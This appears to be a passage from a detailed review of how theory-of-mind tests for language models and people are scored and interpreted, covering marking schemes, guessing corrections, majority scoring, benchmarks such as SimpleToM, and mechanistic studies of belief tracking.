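The new questions about nested beliefs from You and colleagues are more informative because they block many of the shortcuts in older tests. When GPT-6 Sol answered directly, it got 92% right with one belief and 32.5% with four. The researchers then had the model turn each story into a record of who saw what and who knew about it, and an ordinary computer program worked out the answers from that record. This method got 76% right with four beliefs. GPT-6 Sol could evidently extract most of the necessary information from the stories,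 but often failed to put it together when answering directly.

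## How scores are calculated and put on a common scale

Claude's 0.83 on the sarcasm stories is a normalised score, which fits any test onto a scale from 0 to 1:

normalised score = points earned / points available

Claude earned 5 of the 6 points for the three sarcasm stories, a score of 0.83. Dividing points earned by points available puts a 6-point test and a 24-point test on the same scale, but the result doesn't show what a test-taker had to do to earn a point.

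Happé marked explanations only as right or wrong, so someone who gave a correct but vague explanation for every Strange Story, such as "to mislead them" for the captured soldier, would probably score 1.00. The same answers would score 0.50 under White and colleagues' guide, which gives each explanation two, one or no points.

Normalised scores also ignore how hard the questions were. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying AI Psychology*, recommend item response theory, which estimates a test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is

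1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

A test-taker has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when their ability equals its difficulty, and about a 73% chance when their ability is one unit higher. Researchers who know the difficulties can compare people who answered different questions. Estimating the difficulties requires many test-takers, but the five main experiments with language models tested three to eleven models each.

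### The two Leiden marking schemes

De Haan and colleagues write that they used van Duijn and colleagues' metric, except that they marked a model's displayed reasoning instead of a separate explanation. However, the two papers' marking rules differ.

In 2023, a Strange Story or Sally-Anne item could earn one point for the closed answer and up to two for the reason, and the researchers divided the total by three. In 2026, the answer and the reason together could earn up to two points, and the researchers divided the total by two. The maximum score per item was therefore 1 in both years.

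| Response | 2023 score | 2026 score |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, fully right reason | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Right answer, half-right reason | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Right answer, wrong reason | 0.33 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, then a correction with a full explanation | Up to 0.67 | 0.50 |

The published scores fit the printed rules. Under the 2023 scheme, three stories would have been worth nine points, so a model that lost one point would have scored 0.89, a model that lost two would have scored 0.78, and no model could have scored 0.83.

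It isn't possible to convert an average from one scheme to the other without the separate marks for answers and reasons. The children's average of 0.45 on the first-order Sally-Anne task is 1.35 points out of three. If every child chose the right location, they earned an average of only 0.35 points for their reasons, which would be about 0.18 under the 2026 scheme. If only 45% chose the right location but all of those gave a full reason, the average would still be 0.45. (Both calculations assume that no child earned points for a reason after choosing the wrong location.)

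The change in marking can't explain the newer models' high scores, because the 2026 scheme is at least as strict in every row of the table. But it makes it harder to say how much models improved, because part of any difference between two scores below the maximum may come from the marking.

Scoring the displayed reasoning may also have helped some models. On the hide-and-seek story, DeepSeek R1 and both versions of Claude gave the final answer that the player simply wanted better cover. DeepSeek R1 and Claude with thinking apparently got one point each, while Claude without thinking got none. Raters may have found more to credit in a long display of reasoning, including explanations that were later rejected.

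### Half marks on the Imposing Memory task

In 2023, each correct true-or-false answer on the Imposing Memory task earned one point, and a wrong answer earned none. De Haan and colleagues' 2026 scores also include half marks.

Some answers received half marks. The test has four factual questions at level 4, so marking each answer only right or wrong would limit scores at that level to 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1. Claude without thinking scored 0.88, which is three and a half out of four. GPT-5's score of 0.75 on the level 3 questions about beliefs also includes a half mark.

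The half marks probably come from the follow-up question. After each true-or-false answer, the researchers asked the model why, and their scheme gives half marks for a nearly correct reason. It also gives half marks if the model changes its answer when asked why, whether towards the right answer or away from it.

The children in 2023 only pressed a button, so a child who guessed had a 50% chance of full marks. In 2026, a model that guessed correctly but then gave a wrong reason should have earned nothing. However, unlike a child, a model that answered wrongly could still earn half the marks.

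### Correcting for guessing

A test-taker who knows nothing will get about half of a set of true-or-false questions right. To allow for this, suppose that someone knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, getting half of the guesses right. The share of correct answers, p, is then

p = k + (1 − k) / 2,

which rearranges to

k = (p − 0.5) / 0.5.

The table applies this correction to the mental-state statements of MoToMQA, the test on which Street and colleagues compared five models with adults.

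| Test-taker | Correct answers | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Adults (majority answers) | 90.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4 | 88.6% | 77.1% |
| Flan-PaLM | 84.3% | 68.6% |
| PaLM | 59.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5% | 5.0% |
| LaMDA | 50.0% | 0% |

Correcting for guessing doubles the gap between GPT-4 and the adults, from 1.8 to 3.6 percentage points, but it also doubles the random error in both scores, so the evidence for a gap is no stronger. The correction is mainly useful for showing how little knowledge a score just above 50% requires. For example, a model that knew fewer than a fifth of the answers and guessed the rest would do as well as PaLM, which scored 59%.

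With more options, chance plays a smaller part. For a question with m options, the correction becomes

(p − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m).

Wilson and colleagues gave their participants seven answer options. Those who had practised and were offered a larger bonus got 45% of the sixth-order questions right, or about 36% after correcting for guessing. On a true-or-false test, 45% would be below the 50% expected from guessing.

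The correction formula assumes that test-takers guess at random when they don't know an answer, but they often don't. LaMDA answered "true" to every statement, and its corrected score is zero only because half of the statements were false. If all of them had been true, it would have scored 100% both before and after correction.

A corrected score can also be negative. GPT-3.5 got 41% of the sixth-order statements right, which gives a corrected score of −18%. With so few statements, this could easily be due to chance. A strongly negative score on a longer test would suggest that the test-taker consistently misread the questions or followed a misleading cue, as GPT-4 did with the labels on transparent containers.

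### From thousands of answers to one majority

The adults' 90.4% in the table was scored by majority vote. Street and colleagues kept only the majority's answer to each statement in each condition, which reduced 29,259 responses to 560 answers, 280 of them about mental states.

A majority is usually right much more often than its individual members are. The next table shows the chance that most of 51 people will be right about a statement if they answer independently and each has the same chance of being right.

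| Each person's chance of being right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 45% | 24% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 76% |
| 60% | 93% |
| 70% | Over 99% |

If 70% of people judged each statement correctly, the majority answers would get an almost perfect score, although a typical person would be wrong about three statements in ten. When a statement misleads most people, the majority answer instead scores below the average participant, because it gets no credit even if 45% of participants were right.

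The majority was right in 253 of the 280 cases, but the average participant's score could be anywhere from about 45% to about 95%. It would be about 45% if barely half of the participants were right in those 253 cases and nobody was right in the other 27, and about 95% if everyone was right in the 253 cases and almost half were right in the rest. The real figure is probably nearer the top, because the stories were short and the questions were simple for most orders, but the majority score alone isn't enough to confirm this.

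Street and colleagues used the majority answer because they had one answer per statement from each model and wanted the same from people. This is fair in one respect. Their 50% threshold for models selects the answer a model would give more than half the time if asked the same question repeatedly, so both sides benefit from the same smoothing. The comparison is between GPT-4's preferred answers and those of a crowd.

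An alternative would be to compare the average of the individual human answers with the average probability the model gave to the correct answer. A model that gave the correct answer a probability of 55% would then earn 0.55 instead of a full point. This would keep the difference between a confident answer and a near tie, for people as well as models.

No method of scoring could show what percentage of adults GPT-4 outperformed, because each participant judged only one statement.

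### Difference scores and norms in clinical practice

Clinicians usually want to know whether a patient has unusual difficulty understanding minds. A low score on the Strange Stories could also come from poor memory or comprehension, so some researchers subtract the score on control stories from it.

Beuriat, Cohen-Zimerman and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of the role of the cerebellum in cognitive theory of mind*, compared scores on the Strange Stories and the control stories for 193 veterans with penetrating head injuries from the Vietnam War and 52 veterans without brain injuries. On average, the injured veterans scored 0.40 points higher on the Strange Stories than on the control stories, and the other veterans scored 0.08 points lower. These figures are differences in points, not normalised scores. The gap between the groups was well within what chance would produce. When the researchers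 looked for a link between scores and the location of the injury, they also allowed for its size and for the veterans' education, intelligence before the injury, working memory and verbal comprehension.

Difference scores can mislead when the control score is low. On MoToMQA, subtracting the factual score from the mental-state score gives −7.1 points for the adults, −5.7 for GPT-4 and 0 for LaMDA. LaMDA's result looks best only because it scored equally poorly on both kinds of statement. A difference score is therefore useful only alongside the two scores used to calculate it.

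Subtraction also adds up the random errors of the two scores. If both scores vary by the same amount, the reliability of the difference is

(average reliability − correlation) / (1 − correlation).

Inzunza and colleagues report reliabilities of .57 and .68 and a correlation of .42 for the Swedish version of the Imposing Memory task. With these figures, the formula gives a reliability of about .35 for the difference between the two scores. This estimate is rough because the figures come from two groups who took slightly different versions, but a difference that unreliable would be of little use for assessing any one person.

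Clinicians also compare a patient's scores with norms, which are the results of healthy people of a similar background. Trognon, Koïdé and colleagues (2026), in *A multidimensional normative framework for fine-grained social cognition assessment with the BCS*, worked on norms for a French set of tests that includes first-order and second-order belief tasks and faux pas stories. The original norms divided healthy adults into five age groups and three levels of education. About 145 people did the theory-of-mind tasks, so the 15 combinations averaged fewer than ten people each. Trognon and colleagues grouped people by age or sex only where the data showed a difference, and they found no clear change with age on the theory-of-mind tasks.

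They also replaced standard deviations with percentiles. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average, and it is a poor guide when most people score near the maximum. Suppose 100 healthy adults take a 16-point test, and 80 of them score 16, 15 score 15, and 5 score 14. The average is 15.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.54, so a score of 14 is more than three standard deviations below average. If scores followed a bell curve, fewer than one person in a thousand would score that low, but in this group five in a hundred did. A percentile is based on how many people actually got each score, so a clinician who uses it is less likely to mistake two vague answers for a serious impairment.

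A language model has no age or schooling, so it has no obvious reference group. Researchers can still report where its score falls among those of individual adults, as long as each adult took the whole test. Strachan and colleagues' study would allow this because about 50 people completed each of its tests.

### Marking by models and multiple choice

Li and colleagues used language models to mark open answers, which takes time to do by hand. They tested nine models on their benchmark, which has 13 sets of questions on subjects such as personality, values and theory of mind. It includes 11 Strange Stories items and 18 Imposing Memory statements from the Leiden study. GPT-4 and Llama3-70b marked the Strange Stories answers, and their agreement rate was above 0.8 for every model tested.

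That figure is weaker evidence of reliable marking than it appears. If answers were marked only right or wrong, two raters who each gave full marks to a random 90% of them would agree 82% of the time. Weighted kappa, which Li and colleagues used for the personality tests, accounts for chance agreement and would have been more informative here. Both raters were also among the nine models that took the test, so each marked its own answers. Two models can also agree on a mark that a trained person would reject. Devine and colleagues' neural network is a better precedent, because they checked its marks against those of human raters.

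Li and colleagues also checked whether models gave the same answers to parallel forms, which are two versions of a test that should be equally difficult. For the Imposing Memory task, they changed the characters' names and genders, and every model's answers matched more than 90% of the time. This is good evidence that the answers did not depend on particular names, but matching answers can still be wrong, since a model like LaMDA would match perfectly by answering "true" both times.

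The language model Mixtral-8x7B got 15 of the 18 Imposing Memory statements right (83.3%) but did badly on false-belief stories in which someone moves an object. Someone guessing would get 15 or more right only about once in 260 attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the Imposing Memory score. A combined theory-of-mind score would have hidden the contrast between the two tasks, and it would have depended on how many questions of each kind the researchers included.

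ToMBench uses multiple-choice questions, including for its version of the Strange Stories, so it doesn't need raters. This makes marking quick and consistent, but it changes the task because test-takers only have to recognise the right answer instead of thinking of it themselves. For example, when asked why the captured soldier told the truth, they can pick the double bluff from a list, sometimes by ruling out the other options. There are also no half marks, so someone with a vague understanding may get full marks or none, depending on what the wrong options are.

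The correction for guessing also depends on the number of options. The graduate students who took ToMBench's faux pas questions got 80.4% right. Corrected for guessing, their score would be about 61% if every question had two options and 74% if every question had four. The test mixes questions with different numbers of options, so a single correction for the whole test would be wrong.

### What a report should state

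The most useful thing researchers can publish is the mark for every answer, with the answer itself. Other researchers can then apply a different marking scheme, correct for guessing or leave out a faulty question. They can do this properly only if the report also gives:

- **The marking rule:** an example for each mark, and what happens when the answer is right but the reason is wrong. It should also state whether raters marked a model's displayed reasoning, and whether a model could correct itself.
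- **The raters:** who or what marked the answers, whether they knew which were from people, and how often they agreed beyond chance.
- **The questions:** how many there were of each type and order, how many points each was worth, and what someone would score by guessing or by always giving the same answer.
- **The average:** whether it gives equal weight to points, stories or levels. Claude's 92% on the Imposing Memory task without thinking is an average of nine level scores, although some levels had more questions than others.
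- **The control scores:** the actual scores on factual questions or control stories, not just the difference.
- **The human scores:** the spread of individual results as well as the average, with people's ages, their first language, and whether they could reread the story. A majority score needs a clear label.
- **The model:** its exact version, the date, the settings, and how many times it answered each question. Without Claude's version number, nobody can repeat that part of de Haan and colleagues' experiment exactly.

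## What a high score shows about social reasoning

GPT-5 got full marks on the Strange Stories and lost only half a point on the Imposing Memory task. Someone who concludes from this that GPT-5 has theory of mind could mean any of the following.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model answers these questions correctly. | A fairly marked score that neither guessing nor always giving the same answer could produce |
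| It also answers new ones correctly. | High scores on unpublished stories with new plots, including stories in which the usual answer is wrong |
| It represents characters' mental states internally. | Experiments that locate such a representation and show that changing it changes the answer |
| It uses what it infers when it deals with someone. | Observations of what it does with a partner whose beliefs or intentions it has to work out |

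A high score shows that GPT-5 can answer these particular questions, but it is less clear how well models answer new ones. Rewriting the Strange Stories barely lowered the scores of the large models of 2023. But when You and colleagues gave leading models of 2026 new questions about deeply nested beliefs, the models often answered incorrectly.

A test score can't settle the claims about internal representation and live interaction, because a model could answer every question correctly without either claim being true. Neither claim implies the other, since a model might represent a user's belief accurately but ignore it when replying, or reply well without representing the belief at all.

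### Why people's scores mean more

Psychologists care about scores on the Strange Stories and the Imposing Memory task because people who score higher also tend to differ in other ways. Teachers rate children with higher Strange Stories scores as somewhat more socially competent, and adults who do well on the Imposing Memory task tend to have more close friends. Correlations like these are an important part of the evidence for construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures.

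The correlations come from people, so they don't show what else a model with a high score can do. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* that when we test people with questions, we assume that someone who can predict what others will do will also use the prediction when deciding how to act. That may not be true of a language model.

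Hu and colleagues make a similar point with the mirror test, in which an animal or a child with a red dot on its forehead looks in a mirror. Touching the dot counts as a sign of self-recognition. An engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but this would show neither that it recognises itself nor that the test is useless for children.

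Researchers could check whether test scores are linked to social skill by testing many models and separately measuring how well each one deals with people. They would have to control for general ability, because newer and larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so the two measures might correlate even if the test had nothing to do with social skill. The best models also score so close to the maximum on both tests that their scores vary little, which makes any correlation hard to detect.

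### The two criteria of Quesque and Rossetti

Quesque and Rossetti (2020), in *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, reviewed the classic tests and concluded that most of them don't require people to represent anyone else's mental state. The review is the source of the two requirements that de Haan and colleagues use. *Human but not robotic gaze facilitates action prediction* gives their names:

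- **Mentalising:** No simpler process can explain a correct answer.
- **Non-merging:** The test-taker has to keep another person's mental state separate from their own.

*The impact of state and trait general and social anxiety* uses a looser mentalising criterion, which only requires a task to involve attributing mental states to others. Almost any story about people would meet it, so the stricter criterion is more useful for judging language models.

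Montgomery and colleagues report that the Strange Stories and false-belief tasks meet both criteria. Tests of reading expressions from eyes do not, because people can pass them by recognising and sorting what they see. This conclusion applies to whole tests taken by people, and individual items can be weaker.

*What Do You Have in Mind?* gives an example of a Strange Story in which a mother brings her daughter's favourite meal. The girl is unappreciative, and her mother says, "That's what I call politeness!" The test-taker has to say whether this is true and why the mother said it.

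The item is a poor test of non-merging. Most readers will think the girl was rude, as her mother does, so a reader who gives only their own opinion will probably also match the mother's. The captured-soldier story is a better test because the reader knows the tanks are in the mountains and has to recognize that the captors will believe otherwise.

What a high score shows under the mentalising criterion depends on who takes the test. A child might answer correctly by using the rule that praise after bad behaviour is sarcastic, but would probably have learned that rule from dealing with people. A language model could have learned it from text, or could have read the test story along with its marking guide. Psychologists designing a test for children had no reason to rule that out.

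One statement in the Leiden version of the Imposing Memory Task is that Hannah had thought Ama knew that Abi had gone home sick. Readers have to set aside what they know about Ama and consider only what Hannah thought, which one of de Haan and colleagues' models failed to do. The item is therefore a good test of non-merging, but it is a weaker test of mentalising because readers have a 50% chance of guessing correctly and may be able to answer by following only part of the chain of who thought what.

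### Shortcuts, computations and results

Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024) named their paper *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. According to Hu and colleagues, Shapira's team tested models on a wide range of tasks and found that the models often failed altered versions. The team concluded that shallow shortcuts could explain the models' apparent abilities. As with Ullman's alterations, a model's reliance on a shortcut becomes apparent when the usual answer is wrong.

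Fair alterations are hard to write. In one of Shapira and colleagues' items, an engineer finds a hard drive of audio files labelled "video files". Her boss tells her that it contains audio and that she should ignore the label. She should believe him, but the story introduces the label with "yet, confusingly", which leads the reader to expect that somebody will be confused. Shapira and colleagues suggest that training models to be cooperative may make them give too much weight to the false label.

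The results also apply only to the models tested. In de Haan and colleagues' study, reasoning models got most of the altered stories right. Hu and colleagues warn that this kind of improvement can mislead, because a company may train its model on published failures, and the model then passes those items without working any differently. They compare this to adding a row to a multiplication table each time someone finds a problem it doesn't cover. New stories like de Haan and colleagues' can't have appeared word for word in the training data, but a model could still have learned the published types of alteration.

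Hu and colleagues argue that much of the dispute over whether language models have theory of mind comes from two meanings of "having" it. One is that a model infers the same mental states from actions as people do. The other is that it reaches them by the same computation. Most positive claims use the first meaning and most negative claims use the second, so both can be right.

They think researchers should concentrate on the computation behind social reasoning, because nobody can write a test for every situation in which people reason about minds. They recommend tests based on a theory of how people reason about minds. One theory is that people assume others pursue their goals efficiently, and use that assumption to infer the goal from the action. A model could learn from scenes where someone crosses a bridge to save effort, and then be tested on a scene where the shortcut is a hole in a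 barrier.

Psychologists don't agree on what computation people use to infer mental states. Hu and colleagues mention other accounts, in which people imagine what they would do themselves or read mental states more directly from visible cues. Until researchers know which account is right, they can't tell whether a model uses the same computation as people. A mismatch would not show that the model reasons badly, since a calculator multiplies well without using the method children learn at school.

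Riemer and colleagues argue that a capability should be defined by the problem it solves, whatever the method. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* similarly treats theory of mind in models as useful "regardless of its origin", though it calls the ability fragile in unfamiliar conditions. *Understanding Large Language Models* adds that a simple training objective, such as predicting the next word, doesn't rule out complex cognition.

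The best argument for judging a model by its behavior, regardless of the mechanism behind it, is that we judge people this way. We trust a colleague's tact without knowing how their brain produces it. But we know much more about how people who are tactful in one situation behave in others than we do about models, so anyone who disregards the mechanism needs to test models more widely. Judging by behavior seems right for deciding whether to rely on a model for a particular job, as long as the tests resemble the job, but few jobs resemble answering questions about strangers in a short story.

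### Do models act on what they infer?

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested whether models that recognise what a character doesn't know can also predict and judge what the character does. GPT-4 and Claude models wrote 3,600 two-sentence stories, and the researchers kept the 1,147 that three human checkers all approved. In one, a can of crisps has mould in it, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till. Each story has three questions with two possible answers:

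- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
- Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable?

The researchers later added newer models. The table shows results for five of the 21.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
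| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

GPT-4o usually called Mary's purchase unreasonable, scoring 15.3% where guessing would give 50%. The awareness scores in the table differ by less than three points, while the judgment scores differ by about 50. A near-perfect score on the question about Mary's mind is therefore a poor predictor of a model's scores on the other two questions.

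In one scenario that GPT-4o got wrong, a venomous snake is hidden in Emily's toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the box. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. When the researchers told it to think step by step, its reasoning covered the danger of a bite at length but not the fact that the neighbour couldn't see the snake, and it gave the same answer.

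Putting the model's own answer about awareness into the prompt helped a lot. GPT-4o's behaviour score rose to 82.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to 96.9%. Claude's judgment score also rose, from 24.9% to 84.1%, but GPT-4o's reached only 42.2%. These models could often use the information when the prompt included it, but they didn't reliably use it on their own.

The design has a flaw similar to the one in the faux pas test. The main character is unaware in every story, so a model that always answered "no" to the awareness question would get a perfect score on it. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, got 91.8% on awareness but only 22.1% on behaviour, while the larger Llama-3.2-3B got 62.1% on awareness. The smaller model's higher awareness score is more likely due to a habit of answering "no" than to a better understanding of minds. Such a habit probably doesn't explain the results of models like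 GPT-5, but the test still needs stories in which the character does know.

In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) asked whether the weaker scores mean that models lack an ability or that they have it but don't apply it. They tested three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.4% on awareness and 28.9% on behaviour. Its behaviour score rose to 63.2% with a reminder, and to 69.7% when the researchers also trained it briefly on a related question before each test question.

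Giving the model a related question and its answer, without any training, raised the behaviour score to 66.0%. But the judgment score fell from 26.2% to 14.0%, which suggests that the model didn't get better at applying beliefs in general. Some of the gains may come from learning which kind of answer the test counts as correct. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show that the models already had the necessary knowledge.

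They also used DynToM, a test of how characters' mental states change over several scenes. Even with a table of the correct mental states in the prompt, the models often failed to work out how those states were connected, and scored only 42.2%, 22.0% and 14.5%. Each question had seven or eight options, so the lowest score is about what guessing would give.

All these questions are still about characters in a story. Riemer and colleagues had models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. They distinguish literal theory of mind, predicting what someone will do, from functional theory of mind, adapting to it. A win was worth one point and a loss cost one, so the best strategy earned almost a point per round. For each model, the researchers calculated

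points lost per round = (best possible total − total earned) / number of rounds.

| Player | Opponent's moves predicted | Points lost per round |
|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.083 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 63.7% | 0.074 |

A player who chooses at random loses one point per round on this measure, so LLaMA-2 70B did barely better than chance. It would have lost only 0.048 points if it had played the winning reply to its own predictions. The DeepSeek model played very well even though its predictions were often wrong. However, it did badly when the opponent's move depended on the model's previous one, losing 0.906 points per round.

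The results show that a player can predict an opponent's moves well without playing well, and the reverse. They are weaker evidence about theory of mind, because expecting "rock" after fifty rounds of "rock" takes no idea of what the opponent wants or believes. A program that learned only from past moves and rewards also played well. By Quesque and Rossetti's mentalising criterion, this game doesn't test theory of mind. Riemer and colleagues recommend richer games, such as Codenames and Hanabi, in which players have to consider what a partner knows. Ackerman's game about telling a teammate what is in a container comes closer to testing theory of mind, because the right move depends on what the teammate believes.

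The models in the rock, paper, scissors experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and the newest model in *SimpleToM* is GPT-5. The leading models of late 2026 may well do better on both.

### How models keep track of beliefs

Some researchers examine a model's internal activity instead of its answers. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activity inside Mistral-7B-Instruct to estimate what was true from a particular character's point of view. A successful probe shows that the activity contains this information, but the model might not use it. Researchers therefore also change the activity and check whether the answer changes.

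Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) did this with two Llama models and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a different drink, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. If the character couldn't have seen it being filled, the right answer is "unknown".

They found that the model works roughly as follows:

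1. It labels each character, container and drink by order of appearance, as first or second.
2. It stores the labels of the character and container together with the drink.
3. When the question names a character and a container, it uses their labels to find the label of the matching drink.
4. It uses that label to retrieve the drink itself.

The best evidence comes from copying internal activity from one story to another. In the original story, beer comes first and coffee second, and the correct answer is coffee. In the other story, tea comes first and is the correct answer. The researchers copied the activity at the last word of the tea story's prompt to the same place in the coffee story. Copying it late in Llama-3-70B's processing changed the answer to "tea". Copying it somewhat earlier changed the answer to "beer". At that stage, the model was evidently representing something like "the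 first drink", which in the coffee story is beer.

When the text states that one character can see the other, the model adds a step to look up what the other character did. This is good evidence of an orderly procedure, at least for stories like these. However, the experiments used 80 examples at a time, all of which the model had answered correctly, so they show how it reaches correct answers but don't measure how often it does.

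The procedure may not be specific to reasoning about minds. Matching a name and a container to a drink would be just as useful for answering a question about who ordered what. Sahin and colleagues found that one model used largely the same components to handle false beliefs and outdated photographs, which supports this possibility.

*Mechanist* (2026) describes a related problem, in which models confuse what is true with what someone believes. A model that correctly places the 2026 World Cup final in New Jersey may change its answer to Los Angeles after reading that James thinks it is there. It may also answer "New Jersey" when asked what James thinks. The researchers found such errors in GPT, Gemini and Claude models, among others. In Pythia, a family of base models, they identified attention heads tied to both stating the fact and reporting the belief. These heads became important as the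 two abilities developed during training, which fits the earlier evidence that much of the ability to answer simple belief questions appears before instruction tuning.

These experiments test what a character believes about an object or a fact. They include nothing like the white lies in the Strange Stories, or the higher orders of the Imposing Memory task, where someone thinks about what a third person wants a fourth to believe. Longer chains might reuse the same lookups, but testing that would take a separate experiment. It is also not obvious how the procedure could be used to work out why a girl pretends to like a pile of books.

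### When a low score misleads

A model can fail for reasons that have little to do with understanding minds. GPT-4's poor faux pas score came largely from caution, and some of the points that newer models lost on the Strange Stories depended on a debatable answer about hiding in a shed.

Putting a scene into words can also change the task. Hu and colleagues imagine a version of the transparent-bag story which mentions that Sam cannot smell or taste what is inside. A reader may wonder why the writer included this fact and conclude that Sam must rely on the label alone, whereas someone watching the scene would learn nothing from the same fact.

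The judgment question in *SimpleToM* may have a similar weakness. Calling Mary's purchase of mouldy crisps "reasonable" could mean that it made sense given what she knew, or that it was a good idea given the facts. The first reading is more natural, and Gu and colleagues report that people were more consistent across the three questions than models were. Still, researchers could find out how much of the low score comes from the wording by asking whether Mary's choice made sense given what she knew. That wording would also give the model a hint, so they would need to report results for both versions.

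Hu and colleagues make an exception for models that could cause emotional or physical harm. Developers may want such a model to succeed no matter how confusing the situation is. In that case, a failure matters even if bad wording caused it.

Even the way researchers extract an answer can change the result. *SimpleToM* scores differ greatly between studies for what appear to be the same two models.

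| Model | Gu and colleagues | Saxena and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.4% | 51.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 41.7% | 69.4% |

Gu and colleagues had the models write their answers, while Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities of the possible answers. This may be why the ranking reversed, though differences in the prompts could also have contributed. Llama leads by about 19 points in one study and Qwen by about 18 in the other, so neither result reliably shows which model is better at social reasoning.
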